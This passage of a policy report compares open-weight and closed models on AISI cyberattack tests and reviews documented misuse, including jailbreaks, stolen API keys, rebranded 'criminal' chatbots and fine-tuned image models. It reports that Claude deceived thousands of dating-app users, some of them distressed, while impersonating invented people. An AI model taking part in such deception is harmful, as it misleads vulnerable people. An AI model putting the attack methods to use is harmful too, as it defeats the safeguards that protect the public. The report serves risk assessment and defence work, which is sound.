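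The other tests used simulated company networks. The main one, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to take over, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI's headline figure of a four to seven month lag combines this result with the one from the narrow tasks. In 2025, the same kind of testing showed a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September.

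The headline fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits open models in general. V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months on long attacks.

AISI gives less weight to the network results because it has few networks to test on. When a model stalls partway through, the testers also can't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long job. The networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so they are easier to attack than a well-run company's. But AISI did not tune its setup to get the most out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

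The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, but repeated runs help little if the model gets stuck at the same step each time.

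These are API prices. Running a model privately costs more unless the machines stay busy.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, which looks odd next to AISI's because GLM-5.3 is newer and much better at cyberattacks than GLM-5.2. This is partly because Epoch measures something different. Its cyber index combines many test results into one score, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' scores rest on only a few tests. On this index, GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162).

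The choice of dates probably matters more. Mantell and Stewart compare GLM-5.3 with the closed models of "6-7 months ago", counting back from October, but Z.ai published the weights on 25 August. On that day, the March and April models were roughly four to six months old, which falls within AISI's range. Both ways of counting are reasonable. The lag at release is how long defenders had before the capability became freely available, while the lag on a later date also includes the time since release in which no better open model has appeared.

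In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) reports how far open models lag behind closed ones in general ability, both at release and at a later date. He takes an open model's score on a broad index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and the unchanged model was 93 days behind by 3 December.

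On this measure, leading open models have been two to six months behind at release since 2024, with no steady trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days. Epoch AI estimates that the lag in general capability has averaged four months since January 2026, up from three in its earlier analysis. AISI's estimate of the cyber lag shrank over a similar period, so a general index is a poor substitute for a cyber test.

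Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. For defenders, the useful period starts when they get access. Anthropic's partners had access to Mythos Preview on 7 April, 140 days before the GLM-5.3 weights came out, although the public never got that version.

### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

A lag in months does not show how large the gap in ability is. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure but far behind in cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the best American models, whose filters the testers had switched off. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses. The American models achieved it on about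 20 of the 41 tasks. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models.

By December, open models had matched the large jump that closed models made in the spring, at least on attacks against simulated networks. July's measurements could not show whether this would happen. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three new networks with stronger security than The Last Ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June.

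*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports how often each model completed attacks on test networks. One network resembled a small company that follows basic security guidance and has antivirus software on every machine. Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, Kimi succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in none. Neither model broke into the third network, which has no planted weakness, in 12 attempts each. With so few attempts, the two models could still differ modestly.

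A successful run cost around $42. An attacker would also pay for failed runs, so if those cost about the same, one success would cost roughly $140 on average on the first network and $420 on the second. Running Kimi K3.1 Pro without an API would take more hardware than running GLM-5.3. Its roughly 3 trillion parameters, at one byte each, would fill the memory of 38 chips with 80 gigabytes each. At $2 per chip-hour, five eight-chip servers would cost about $1,900 a day.

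Moonshot said it had curbed the model's hacking ability, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). AISI tested the model as released, without a jailbreak, and the model refused none of the tasks. The two accounts may be compatible, because the curbs may have mainly affected exploit development, which AISI's tests did not cover. Even with the curbs, the model could attack a small company's network by itself.

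Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, about four and a half months before Kimi K3.1 Pro launched and nearly five months before its weights were released. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

| Source | Open model | Kind of test | Lag | Counted to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Narrow cyber tasks | 4 months | Release |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Almost 7 months | Release |
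| Mantell and Stewart | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber tests | 6–7 months | October 2026 |
| Faisal | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Simulated networks | About 4.5 months | Launch, before the weights |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | 64 days | Release of the weights |

### What shortens the lag

Developers of open models can train them on the answers of closed models, which is called distillation. This is cheaper than having a model find good solutions by trial and error, because the closed model's developer has already paid for that. Distillation also weakens provider controls, because a filter that checks for dangerous answers isn't designed to block ordinary coding answers, even if a rival is collecting millions of them.

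People disagree about how much skill distillation transfers. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026, quoted in *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", though they may look comparable on selected tests. The article says this is no longer reliably true. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, did better than Opus 4.6 at finding and exploiting real flaws that the article's publisher had already found, including one at a large American bank. That was a single private test, and even if Z.ai did distil Opus 4.6, its own training may have supplied the extra skill.

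The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so poorly on the hardest exploit tasks. This would make sense if closed models' filters kept the most dangerous answers out of the data Moonshot could collect. But the weakness may not last. GLM-5.3, released a month later, could build complete exploits, which Z.ai credits to its own post-training.

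Filters on dangerous answers would not entirely stop harmful skills from passing from a guarded model to an open one. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* found that training an open model on answers the guarded model permits can still pass on some harmful skill.

More post-training can shorten the lag without any copying. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning in hundreds of fields. In the roughly three months between the two models, Moonshot went from clearly trailing the American models to matching Mythos 5 on AISI's new networks, without pre-training a new model. Stopping all distillation would probably lengthen the lag, but nobody has shown by how much.

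### Estimating the marginal risk of one release

The lag describes when a capability becomes available without controls. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model also needs to estimate how much risk it would add, known as its marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes the best-known method, which has six steps. It also found that research at the time was too thin to settle the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kimi K3 is a useful example because the British and American institutes tested it on the same tasks as its main open predecessor.

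1. *Identify the threat.* The assessor names who would do what to whom. Here, a criminal group with moderate technical skill uses the model to break into small companies' networks and demand a ransom.
2. *Establish the existing risk.* Such groups already break into small companies. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter on open weights that the US telecommunications agency published in 2024, notes that attack tools such as Metasploit are free online. By July 2026 criminals could also download GLM-5.2.
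3. *Establish the existing defences.* Companies can install updates, keep backups that an intruder cannot reach and watch for unusual activity. These measures work in the same way whether or not the intruder has help from a model.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. In The Last Ones, the average rose from step 11 to step 17, and Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.
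5. *Ask how easily people can defend against the added part.* Kimi K3 mostly adds persistence in long attacks, and the existing defences still apply to those. The number of attacks may be a bigger problem, since NTIA warns that it could overwhelm the police.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The simulated network had no defenders. The tests also covered Kimi K3 as released, so they assume that nobody improves it.

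On this evidence, Kimi K3 added a moderate amount of risk beyond GLM-5.2. It was better at long attacks but still failed nine times out of ten on a poorly defended network. The last assumption turned out to be the weakest, because within about three months Moonshot had turned Kimi K3 into a much more capable model. An outside group would have had less money and expertise, but Moonshot's result shows how much the published weights could be improved.

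The measured difference between two models also depends on the test. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that GLM-5.2 solved no challenges in one test suite, whereas Kimi K3 kept track of an attack across several systems and recovered from repeated setbacks. The difference looks large when judged by completed attacks, but Irregular's harder suite shows no difference because neither model solved anything on it.

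### The answer depends on the baseline

Step two relies heavily on the assessor's judgment, because the same test results make Kimi K3 look dangerous or harmless depending on what the assessor assumes it replaces.

| What the attacker could use otherwise | What Kimi K3 adds |
|---|---|
| Search engines and free hacking tools | A great deal: it can carry out half of a long attack by itself |
| GLM-5.2 | Six more steps out of 32, and 8 points on ExploitBench |
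| The best American models with filters off | Nothing |
| The same American models with filters on | Unknown, because it depends on how often the filters stop the attacker |

The third row describes a vetted security researcher, who doesn't need Kimi K3 for attacks, and the fourth row describes most criminals. A company that wants to publish weights will be tempted to compare its model with the strongest closed one and ignore the controls around that model. A company that sells closed models will prefer the first row. OpenAI made a comparison close to the second row when it compared gpt-oss with existing open models.

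The second row is the most informative for a single release, but it doesn't show how small increases compound across releases. Suppose a government allows any release that increases successful attacks by no more than 10%, compared with the models already available. Eight releases that each added 10% would all be allowed, but together they would more than double successful attacks (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1).

Comparing each open release only with the previous one can understate the total increase in capability, a problem Bengio and colleagues warned about. The releases of summer 2026 come close to it. GLM-5.2 scored about 24% on ExploitBench in June, Kimi K3 scored 32% in July, and Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in August. Kimi K3 added 8 points over GLM-5.2, and GLM-5.3 added 22 over Kimi K3, for a total of 30 points in about two months. The 22-point gain is not small, but it is smaller than the increase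 since June because Kimi K3 had already raised the baseline.

Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the models available on 1 January of a given year, would show the total increase since then. But it would also attribute that increase to every later release, including a model that adds nothing to those already published. An assessor therefore needs to measure both the risk a release adds and the total added by all releases since a fixed date. The first measure helps to judge the developer's decision, and the second shows whether society's defences are keeping up.

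Conclusions about marginal risk also become outdated. In 2024 NTIA wrote that no current model, open or closed, gave people more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. A year later, several companies could no longer rule out such help with biological weapons.

### Whether refusing one release achieves anything

Withholding a model prevents no harm if anyone can already download an equivalent one. In that case, a developer can correctly argue that withholding it only punishes honest users.

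Usually, though, the developer expects an equivalent model to appear later. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3, whose weights were due by 27 July, attackers would have waited about four weeks for GLM-5.3, which was better at cyberattacks. If Z.ai had withheld GLM-5.3, they would have waited 71 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, assuming the two are about equally useful to an attacker. These delays are short, but the second is about half as long as Project Glasswing's lead.

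The argument also becomes circular when several developers use it. Z.ai and Moonshot can each justify publishing by pointing to the other. Each may be right about the other, but the capability spreads only because both publish. In 2026 these two companies produced the open models with the strongest published cyber results, so an agreement between them, or a rule that bound both, could have delayed access much longer than either company could have alone.

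How much one developer's refusal achieves depends on who comes next, which in general ability is Amazon. Raschka found that Ergo, whose weights Amazon released on 1 December, had reached the level of Fable 5, the public model that Anthropic released in June. If so, the best American open model came out only 27 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro, though it scored lower. Raschka's index does not measure whether Ergo is also close in cyberattack ability. As more developers get close to the most capable models, any one developer's refusal achieves less, and it matters more that a policy applies to all of them.

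### What defenders can do with six months

A head start helps defenders only to the extent that they use it to get repaired software onto people's machines. The most visible speedup from AI has been in finding flaws, but somebody still has to write and test each fix, and every user has to install it.

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how these stages interact. Suppose defenders get a strong closed model and immediately find 600 serious flaws in a widely used program. The program's makers publish 100 fixes at the end of each month. Each month after a fix is published, half of the machines that still lack it install it. The table gives the share of machines protected against a typical flaw when an equally capable open model arrives. In the slow case, half of the machines take six months to install a fix, as in a hospital that must test every update on its equipment.

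| Speed of repair and installation | 4-month lead | 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 fixes a month, fast installation | 35% | 67% |
| 200 fixes a month, fast installation | 71% | 93% |
| 100 fixes a month, slow installation | 10% | 24% |
| 200 fixes a month, slow installation | 20% | 37% |

Two extra months nearly double the protection in the first row, because by the fourth month many fixes are still unwritten or have only just come out, so the difference between AISI's lower and upper figures matters in practice. Even with a six-month lead and twice as many fixes, the hospital is barely better protected than an ordinary user whose supplier works at the slower speed and has only four months.

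The real situation is less favourable than the table shows. Once a model like GLM-5.3 is available, each new fix briefly increases the danger to anyone who has not installed it, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox. Some attackers will also have used closed models during the lead, through jailbreaks or stolen accounts, so provider control only reduces access during that period.

Defenders seem to have too few people for the later stages. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to cyberattacks were under strain after October's rush of disclosures. He takes this as a sign that the system is working, because people are fixing things. That is fair for the flaws they have reached, but the strain also suggests that a longer list of flaws would not have led to many more repairs.

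Governments have not always made good use of the delay before wider access. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (June 2026) reported that leaders of the Five Eyes countries expected AI to speed up cyber threats dramatically within months, while infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure the risk were slowing preparations. Open models also give defenders some help. The Next Web mentions Antares, a family of open-weight models from the network company Cisco that search code for hidden flaws.

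Each advance in closed models also starts a new delay before open models catch up. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 both failed against AISI's hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models broke into it in every completed run. According to Faisal, AISI expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027. Organisations with security good enough to keep out today's open models therefore have some months to prepare for open models that may get past it.

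### Whether the cyber results apply to biology

AISI states that its figures cover only cyberattacks and support no inference about other abilities. That limit is reasonable because a cyber test can check automatically whether an attack worked, and developers can use the same check to train a model through reinforcement learning. Laboratory work gives much slower feedback, so open models might catch up at a different speed in biology. A written test could miss part of that difference.

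A lead over open models differs between cybersecurity and biology more clearly in its value than in its length. In cybersecurity, six months of repairs make the eventual open model less dangerous for as long as people use the repaired software. No comparable repair exists for human bodies. As a purely hypothetical example, if a model would add a 1% chance per year of a deliberate epidemic, keeping it behind provider controls for six months would avoid about half a percentage point of risk, assuming the controls work. Once an equivalent open model arrived, the full 1% annual risk would begin unless people had built new defences, which Amodei expects to take years at best.

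Some preparation is quicker. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could check orders and customers more strictly, and governments could buy protective equipment. These measures make an attack harder or reduce its damage, but unlike a software fix, they do not remove a weakness.

Making a biological weapon also takes physical work, which gives some protection that cybersecurity lacks. NTIA points out that laboratory work, not information, may be the main obstacle. Getting a model a few months earlier could matter little to a group that needs years to build up a laboratory, but it would matter more to people who already have one and lack only a particular piece of knowledge.

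A short lead over other developers therefore does less to justify an open release in biology than in cybersecurity. If an open model could seriously help someone cause an epidemic, its release would be little more acceptable because others were expected to publish the same ability in five months, since most people would still be as vulnerable after five months of preparation. The developer would have more reason to leave the dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights, and governments would have more reason to require every developer to do so.

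## Which models people have actually misused

Capability tests show what someone could do with a model, but people who mean harm also choose models for their price, convenience and low risk of getting caught. Most published cases of cyberattack and fraud involve ordinary closed models. Customised open models have mattered most for making sexual imagery, although in early 2026 people also used a closed product to make huge numbers of such images. These cases may not represent misuse in general, because much of the evidence comes from the companies that run closed models.

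### Cyberattacks and fraud in the providers' reports

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers seven areas of harm. It describes 27 cases, not counting surveillance and the copying of models by rivals. These are six hacking or credential theft groups, nine influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion), six cases of weapons work, five biological research projects and one dating scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes seven operations, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more.

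| Report | Named cases | Used the publisher's hosted model | Also involved a self-run model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 (five areas) | 27 | 27 | At least 2 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | 2 | 2 | None reported |

All 36 cases involved the publisher's own hosted model, because each company was looking for misuse of its own service. The total therefore doesn't measure how often people misuse open models. The cases do show that people have used closed models for serious crime despite refusals, filters and monitoring.

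In these cases, people used self-run models alongside hosted ones. A defence researcher in China built targeting software with Claude and connected it to a model on a private network. A freelance team in Russia used Claude to write software for attack drones that were to carry a small language model. In OpenAI's case, a man linked to Chinese law enforcement used ChatGPT to edit reports on a large influence campaign whose operators ran the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on their own machines.

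Many of the hackers in Anthropic's report did not pay for their access. One French-speaking activist used only stolen API keys in a month-long campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got inside at least 14 of 42 targets. Stolen keys can also be resold, and the keys' owners pay for the computing. For these users, a closed model costs no more than a downloaded one and doesn't require their own hardware.

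Another group targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to gain access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Every attempt failed. The effort suggests that at least some criminals thought a stronger closed model was worth much more trouble than the open models they could have downloaded.

These hackers customised the software around Claude and didn't need to retrain the model itself. They used stored instructions, records of earlier sessions and programs that divided work among many copies of the model. One group, which included two undergraduates in China, targeted about 50 organisations this way. One of its automated processes found more than a dozen possible new flaws in network equipment in a month.

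Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a similar approach. Attackers experimented with a coding-assistant add-on containing material from more than 85,000 real software flaws. The material steers the model towards flaws it might otherwise overlook, without changing its weights. In cybersecurity, people can therefore get some of the benefit of fine-tuning from an off-the-shelf model.

### How much the models helped

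OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given attackers new offensive abilities in the cyber cases it described in October 2025. The models refused openly malicious requests, so the attackers mostly asked for ordinary pieces of code and put them together elsewhere.

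A year later, Anthropic described a larger effect. Individuals were still using familiar attack methods, but they were running campaigns that would once have needed a team. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that how well users coordinated the AI's work, rather than their technical skill, now separated high-risk users from low-risk ones. The two companies studied different users and models, so better AI may explain only part of the contrast.

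Some attackers now write malware that calls a hosted model as it runs. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to one of Google's smaller Gemini models, which replies with the next tap or swipe. Google disabled the accounts and other assets behind the malware. The developers had planned for something like this and could give the program new API keys without reinstalling it. Even so, providers have a chance to interrupt malware that depends on their APIs.

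Fraud requires even less technical capability from a model. The operators of more than 20 dating apps advertised their service as fully human but used Claude to chat as thousands of invented people. Anthropic counted about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The operators also used other companies' models to make profile pictures and to suggest replies for hired workers to send.

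The operators' instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single conversation showed how the business made its money. Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some with users who were seriously ill or distressed. The operators would have gained almost nothing from using a model with its refusals removed.

OpenAI describes a similar mix of people and AI in Cambodia, where a fake dating agency targeted young Indonesian men through social media advertisements. In another scam, people posing as lawyers offered to recover money that victims had already lost to fraud, and used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages. OpenAI thinks scammers' success depends a good deal on how they reach people, whatever AI they use. A better or less restricted model would therefore not necessarily bring in more victims.

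### What criminal chatbots run on

Criminals also sell chatbots that they advertise as unrestricted. The best known is WormGPT, which appeared on hacker forums in 2023. TechRepublic's *Two WormGPT Clones That Use Grok and Mixtral Found in Underground Forum* (2025) reports that its creator built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model, and that it shut down the same year after attracting publicity. Other sellers then took over the name.

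CyberScoop reports that sellers usually assemble such products from open-source models and other tools. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks got into two later versions and found that one ran on an open-weight model and the other on a closed one. A fourth product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a custom-built AI that ran on its own machines. Google found that it actually used several commercial products, including Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*.

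| Service | First advertised or reported | Ran on | Type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | 2023 | GPT-J | Open-weight |
| xzin0vich-WormGPT | October 2024 | Mistral's Mixtral | Open-weight |
| keanu-WormGPT | February 2025 | xAI's Grok | Closed |
| Xanthorox | By February 2026 | Gemini and other commercial products | Mostly closed |

Four products are too few for a reliable ratio, but they show that a "criminal AI" may be an ordinary model with a new name and hidden instructions. The version built on Mixtral is the most likely exception. Analysts attributed its behaviour to a manipulated prompt but thought someone had probably fine-tuned it too, according to Xataka On's *Cybercriminals Are Selling Unfiltered AI Models*. It had about 7,500 subscribers on Telegram, Information Security Buzz reports, though some of them may never have used it for a crime.

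Google can shut down a service that secretly relies on Gemini by finding and closing its accounts, at least until the seller opens new accounts. Google says it disables such users' projects and accounts. Mistral can't shut down a service this way if the seller has downloaded Mixtral.

Customers also have little way of knowing which model they have bought, so a seller's claim to have trained a powerful model for crime deserves little trust. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, for example, sold cheap access to "Claude" but passed the requests to a different model, and its software stole the customers' Anthropic credentials.

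Better open models may put some of these sellers out of business. In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get round GLM-5.2's refusals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Roye Bass, who studies ransomware at the security company Halcyon, said attackers could now build such tools themselves instead of buying them. But Jason Baker of GuidePoint Security thought many AI-made exploits then in use "just aren't that good". The posts show interest in GLM-5.2 but don't establish that anyone had used it in a successful attack.

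### Sexual imagery

Customised open models have played a much larger part in sexual imagery. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse imagery. Investigators find these images directly, so the finding doesn't depend on what an AI company notices on its own service.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and gets them taken down, published its first large count of AI-generated images in October 2023. It had found 20,254 on a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. As the generators improved, the number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse that the IWF found rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025.

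These counts cover only what analysts found and assessed, so they are far below the true total. They also count images and videos, not the models behind them. The best figures on models come from *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025). Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford searched public sharing sites for image models fine-tuned to depict a particular person and found nearly 35,000. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. About 96% of the models depicted women.

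That is an average of more than 400 downloads for each model. Once one person has trained a model, hundreds of others can make pictures of the same woman without learning how to train one. Some people use such models for fan art or parody, so not every download led to a sexual image, but many of the models' descriptions made a sexual purpose clear.

Both the added likeness and the absence of a provider's filters help the misuser, which helps explain why people took to customised models so early. Image generators also need far less computing power than leading language models, and an ordinary gaming computer is often enough.

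In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok was an off-the-shelf model, and xAI could see every request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate is based on a sample of 20,000 images. It includes images of people in swimwear or underwear, so many of the images may have been legal.

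A customised model could not easily have spread images as quickly as Grok did. Grok's users did not have to download anything, own a powerful computer or train the model on the victim. Grok also posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman whose photograph it had altered.

As the provider, xAI could at least change the product. It limited image generation on X to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, and on 14 January it announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Both measures came about two weeks too late for many of the victims and did not stop the images already circulating.

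The misuse of Grok is strong evidence that keeping a model's weights private isn't enough to make it safe. It doesn't show that provider controls fail when a company applies them seriously, because the most obvious control, refusing requests to undress people in photographs, was missing or very weak.

### Biology: attempts and trials with novices

Nobody has publicly traced a biological attack to an AI model. The closest cases are the five research projects that Anthropic found on its service, and the scientists behind them may have intended no harm. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both good and harm.

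*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026) treats a major cyber, biological or chemical terror attack with AI as still to come. Terrorists already ask chatbots for more ordinary help. The researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram and a rival Islamist group in Nigeria. According to the newsletter dexteringram, a commander had asked a chatbot how motorcycles could cross the trenches around military bases, and his fighters later used the advice to capture a base.

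That attack came to light through interviews with former fighters rather than a provider's report. It fits the expectation in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* that terrorists will mostly rely on commercial and open-source tools and that the effects will be gradual.

Because there have been so few real attempts, trials with novices are the best evidence on whether a model helps. For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic asked people without expert training to write plans for obtaining a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, while the group that also had Opus 4, with its safeguards off, scored 63%. The groups were small and the trial tested only written plans, not the ability to carry them out, but the difference was large enough to worry Anthropic.

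*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested people on computer-based biology problems. Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those with the internet alone. Although the models' safeguards were on, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed. Much of this help was therefore available in 2025 from models with safeguards, although Anthropic and others have since strengthened their biology filters.

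The results were weaker in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless tasks similar to those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

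The group with language models did slightly better on four of the five tasks. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that a novice with a model was 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as one without, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from those models unlikely, but doesn't rule out a useful one.

These trials measure how much a model can help a beginner, which sets an upper limit on what a beginner could gain by getting round its safeguards. That limit was low in the laboratory in mid-2025. It may have risen since, and people with laboratory training might gain more than beginners. None of the trials was designed to compare a guarded closed model with an altered open one.

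### Why closed models dominate the record

A count of published cases can be a misleading measure of which models people misuse, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that 1,000 people misuse closed models and another 1,000 misuse open models on their own machines. Providers detect 200 of the first group and publish 20 of those cases, while police and journalists uncover two cases from the second group. Closed models would then account for 91% of the published cases but only half of the misuse.

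AI companies are fairly open about the limits of their misuse reports. Security Management's *Cyber Crime at Scale* notes that all ten case studies in Anthropic's August 2025 report involved Claude, though criminals probably used other models in similar ways. Anthropic also selects its most notable cases, so the misuse in its reports differs from everyday misuse of Claude. Casper and colleagues point out that open models have no central service through which researchers could track them.

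In October 2025, a man linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. OpenAI found the operation only because he came back at the end of the month and asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI traced matching posts across several websites, and its own models did not appear to have written them.

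ChatGPT refused to help with the campaign, but the campaign went ahead anyway. OpenAI could not identify which model, if any, the team used instead. If the man had edited his own report, the case would not be in the public record. The posts attracted almost no attention, so stopping the campaign would have prevented little harm.

Investigations that start from the harm give a more balanced picture. Those that start from abuse imagery mostly find modified open models. Researchers who identify the models behind criminal chatbots find open and closed ones in similar numbers. In cybersecurity, investigators often can't tell which model was used. For example, Google examined an exploit that criminals had planned to use in a mass attack and concluded from the style of the code that an AI had helped to write it. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, but could not identify it.

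Anthropic's latest report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Z.ai did not publish the weights of GLM-5.3 until 25 August. For nearly all of that period, attackers who wanted the best available help with exploits had a reason to use a closed model. They have less reason now, so attackers' preference for Claude in these cases is a poor guide to what they will choose in 2027.

A Russian espionage group and several capable criminal gangs used Claude, so Saxe went too far in expecting serious attackers to avoid closed models because providers monitor them. But Anthropic's report would not include attackers who avoided Claude. The June case is also mixed evidence. The two Chinese operations used American AI, which OpenAI found ironic because the wider Chinese strategy it had described in February favoured local open-weight models.

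### Lambert's prediction after October 2026

This gap in the record also makes it hard to test the prediction, which Lambert attributed to people who feared open models, that such models would cripple computer infrastructure. Confirming it would require evidence that an open model was used to cause serious damage. Finding a flaw with AI is not enough, particularly if a defender finds it with a closed model.

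October's best-known flaws fall into this last category. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that researchers found two critical flaws in PHP with the help of OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers released fixes on 21 October, after word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as many feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before they were repaired.

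Lambert also mentions that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals on 29 October after a suspected theft. He considers the incident weak evidence about AI because hackers had been robbing such companies for years.

| Event | Part played by AI | Known harm | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit for a mass attack, reported by Google in May | Helped criminals find and exploit a flaw | Google may have prevented the attack | Unidentified, probably not Gemini |
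| PHP flaws, October | Helped researchers find them | Successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers; some sites limited access | OpenAI and Google models for the discovery; attackers' models unknown |
| Binance, October | Unknown | Suspected theft and paused withdrawals | Unknown |
| Epoch AI's Firefox exploits, September and October | Built working exploits | None, because it was research | GLM-5.3 |

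Only the last row involves a known open model, and the attackers in that case were researchers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass attack through the PHP flaws as of 26 October. On this evidence, Lambert's prediction that open models would not cripple public infrastructure had held.

The evidence gives much weaker support to the idea that open models did little harm. If a criminal used GLM-5.3 on a private server to break into a company, investigators would probably see only the break-in, much as Google saw only the exploit, so the lack of such attacks traced to open models is weak evidence that few happened. A large failure of power, banking or hospital systems would be visible whatever caused it, so the absence of one does support Lambert's view.

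Some of the warnings were also more cautious than the prediction Lambert describes. He quotes Anthropic's April announcement, which said the fallout from the spread of such capabilities "could be severe". Anthropic gave no date there and didn't call disaster certain, so a few quiet months cannot disprove the warning. Rob Wiblin's warning was firmer, but it was about April, before Project Glasswing had done much of its work.

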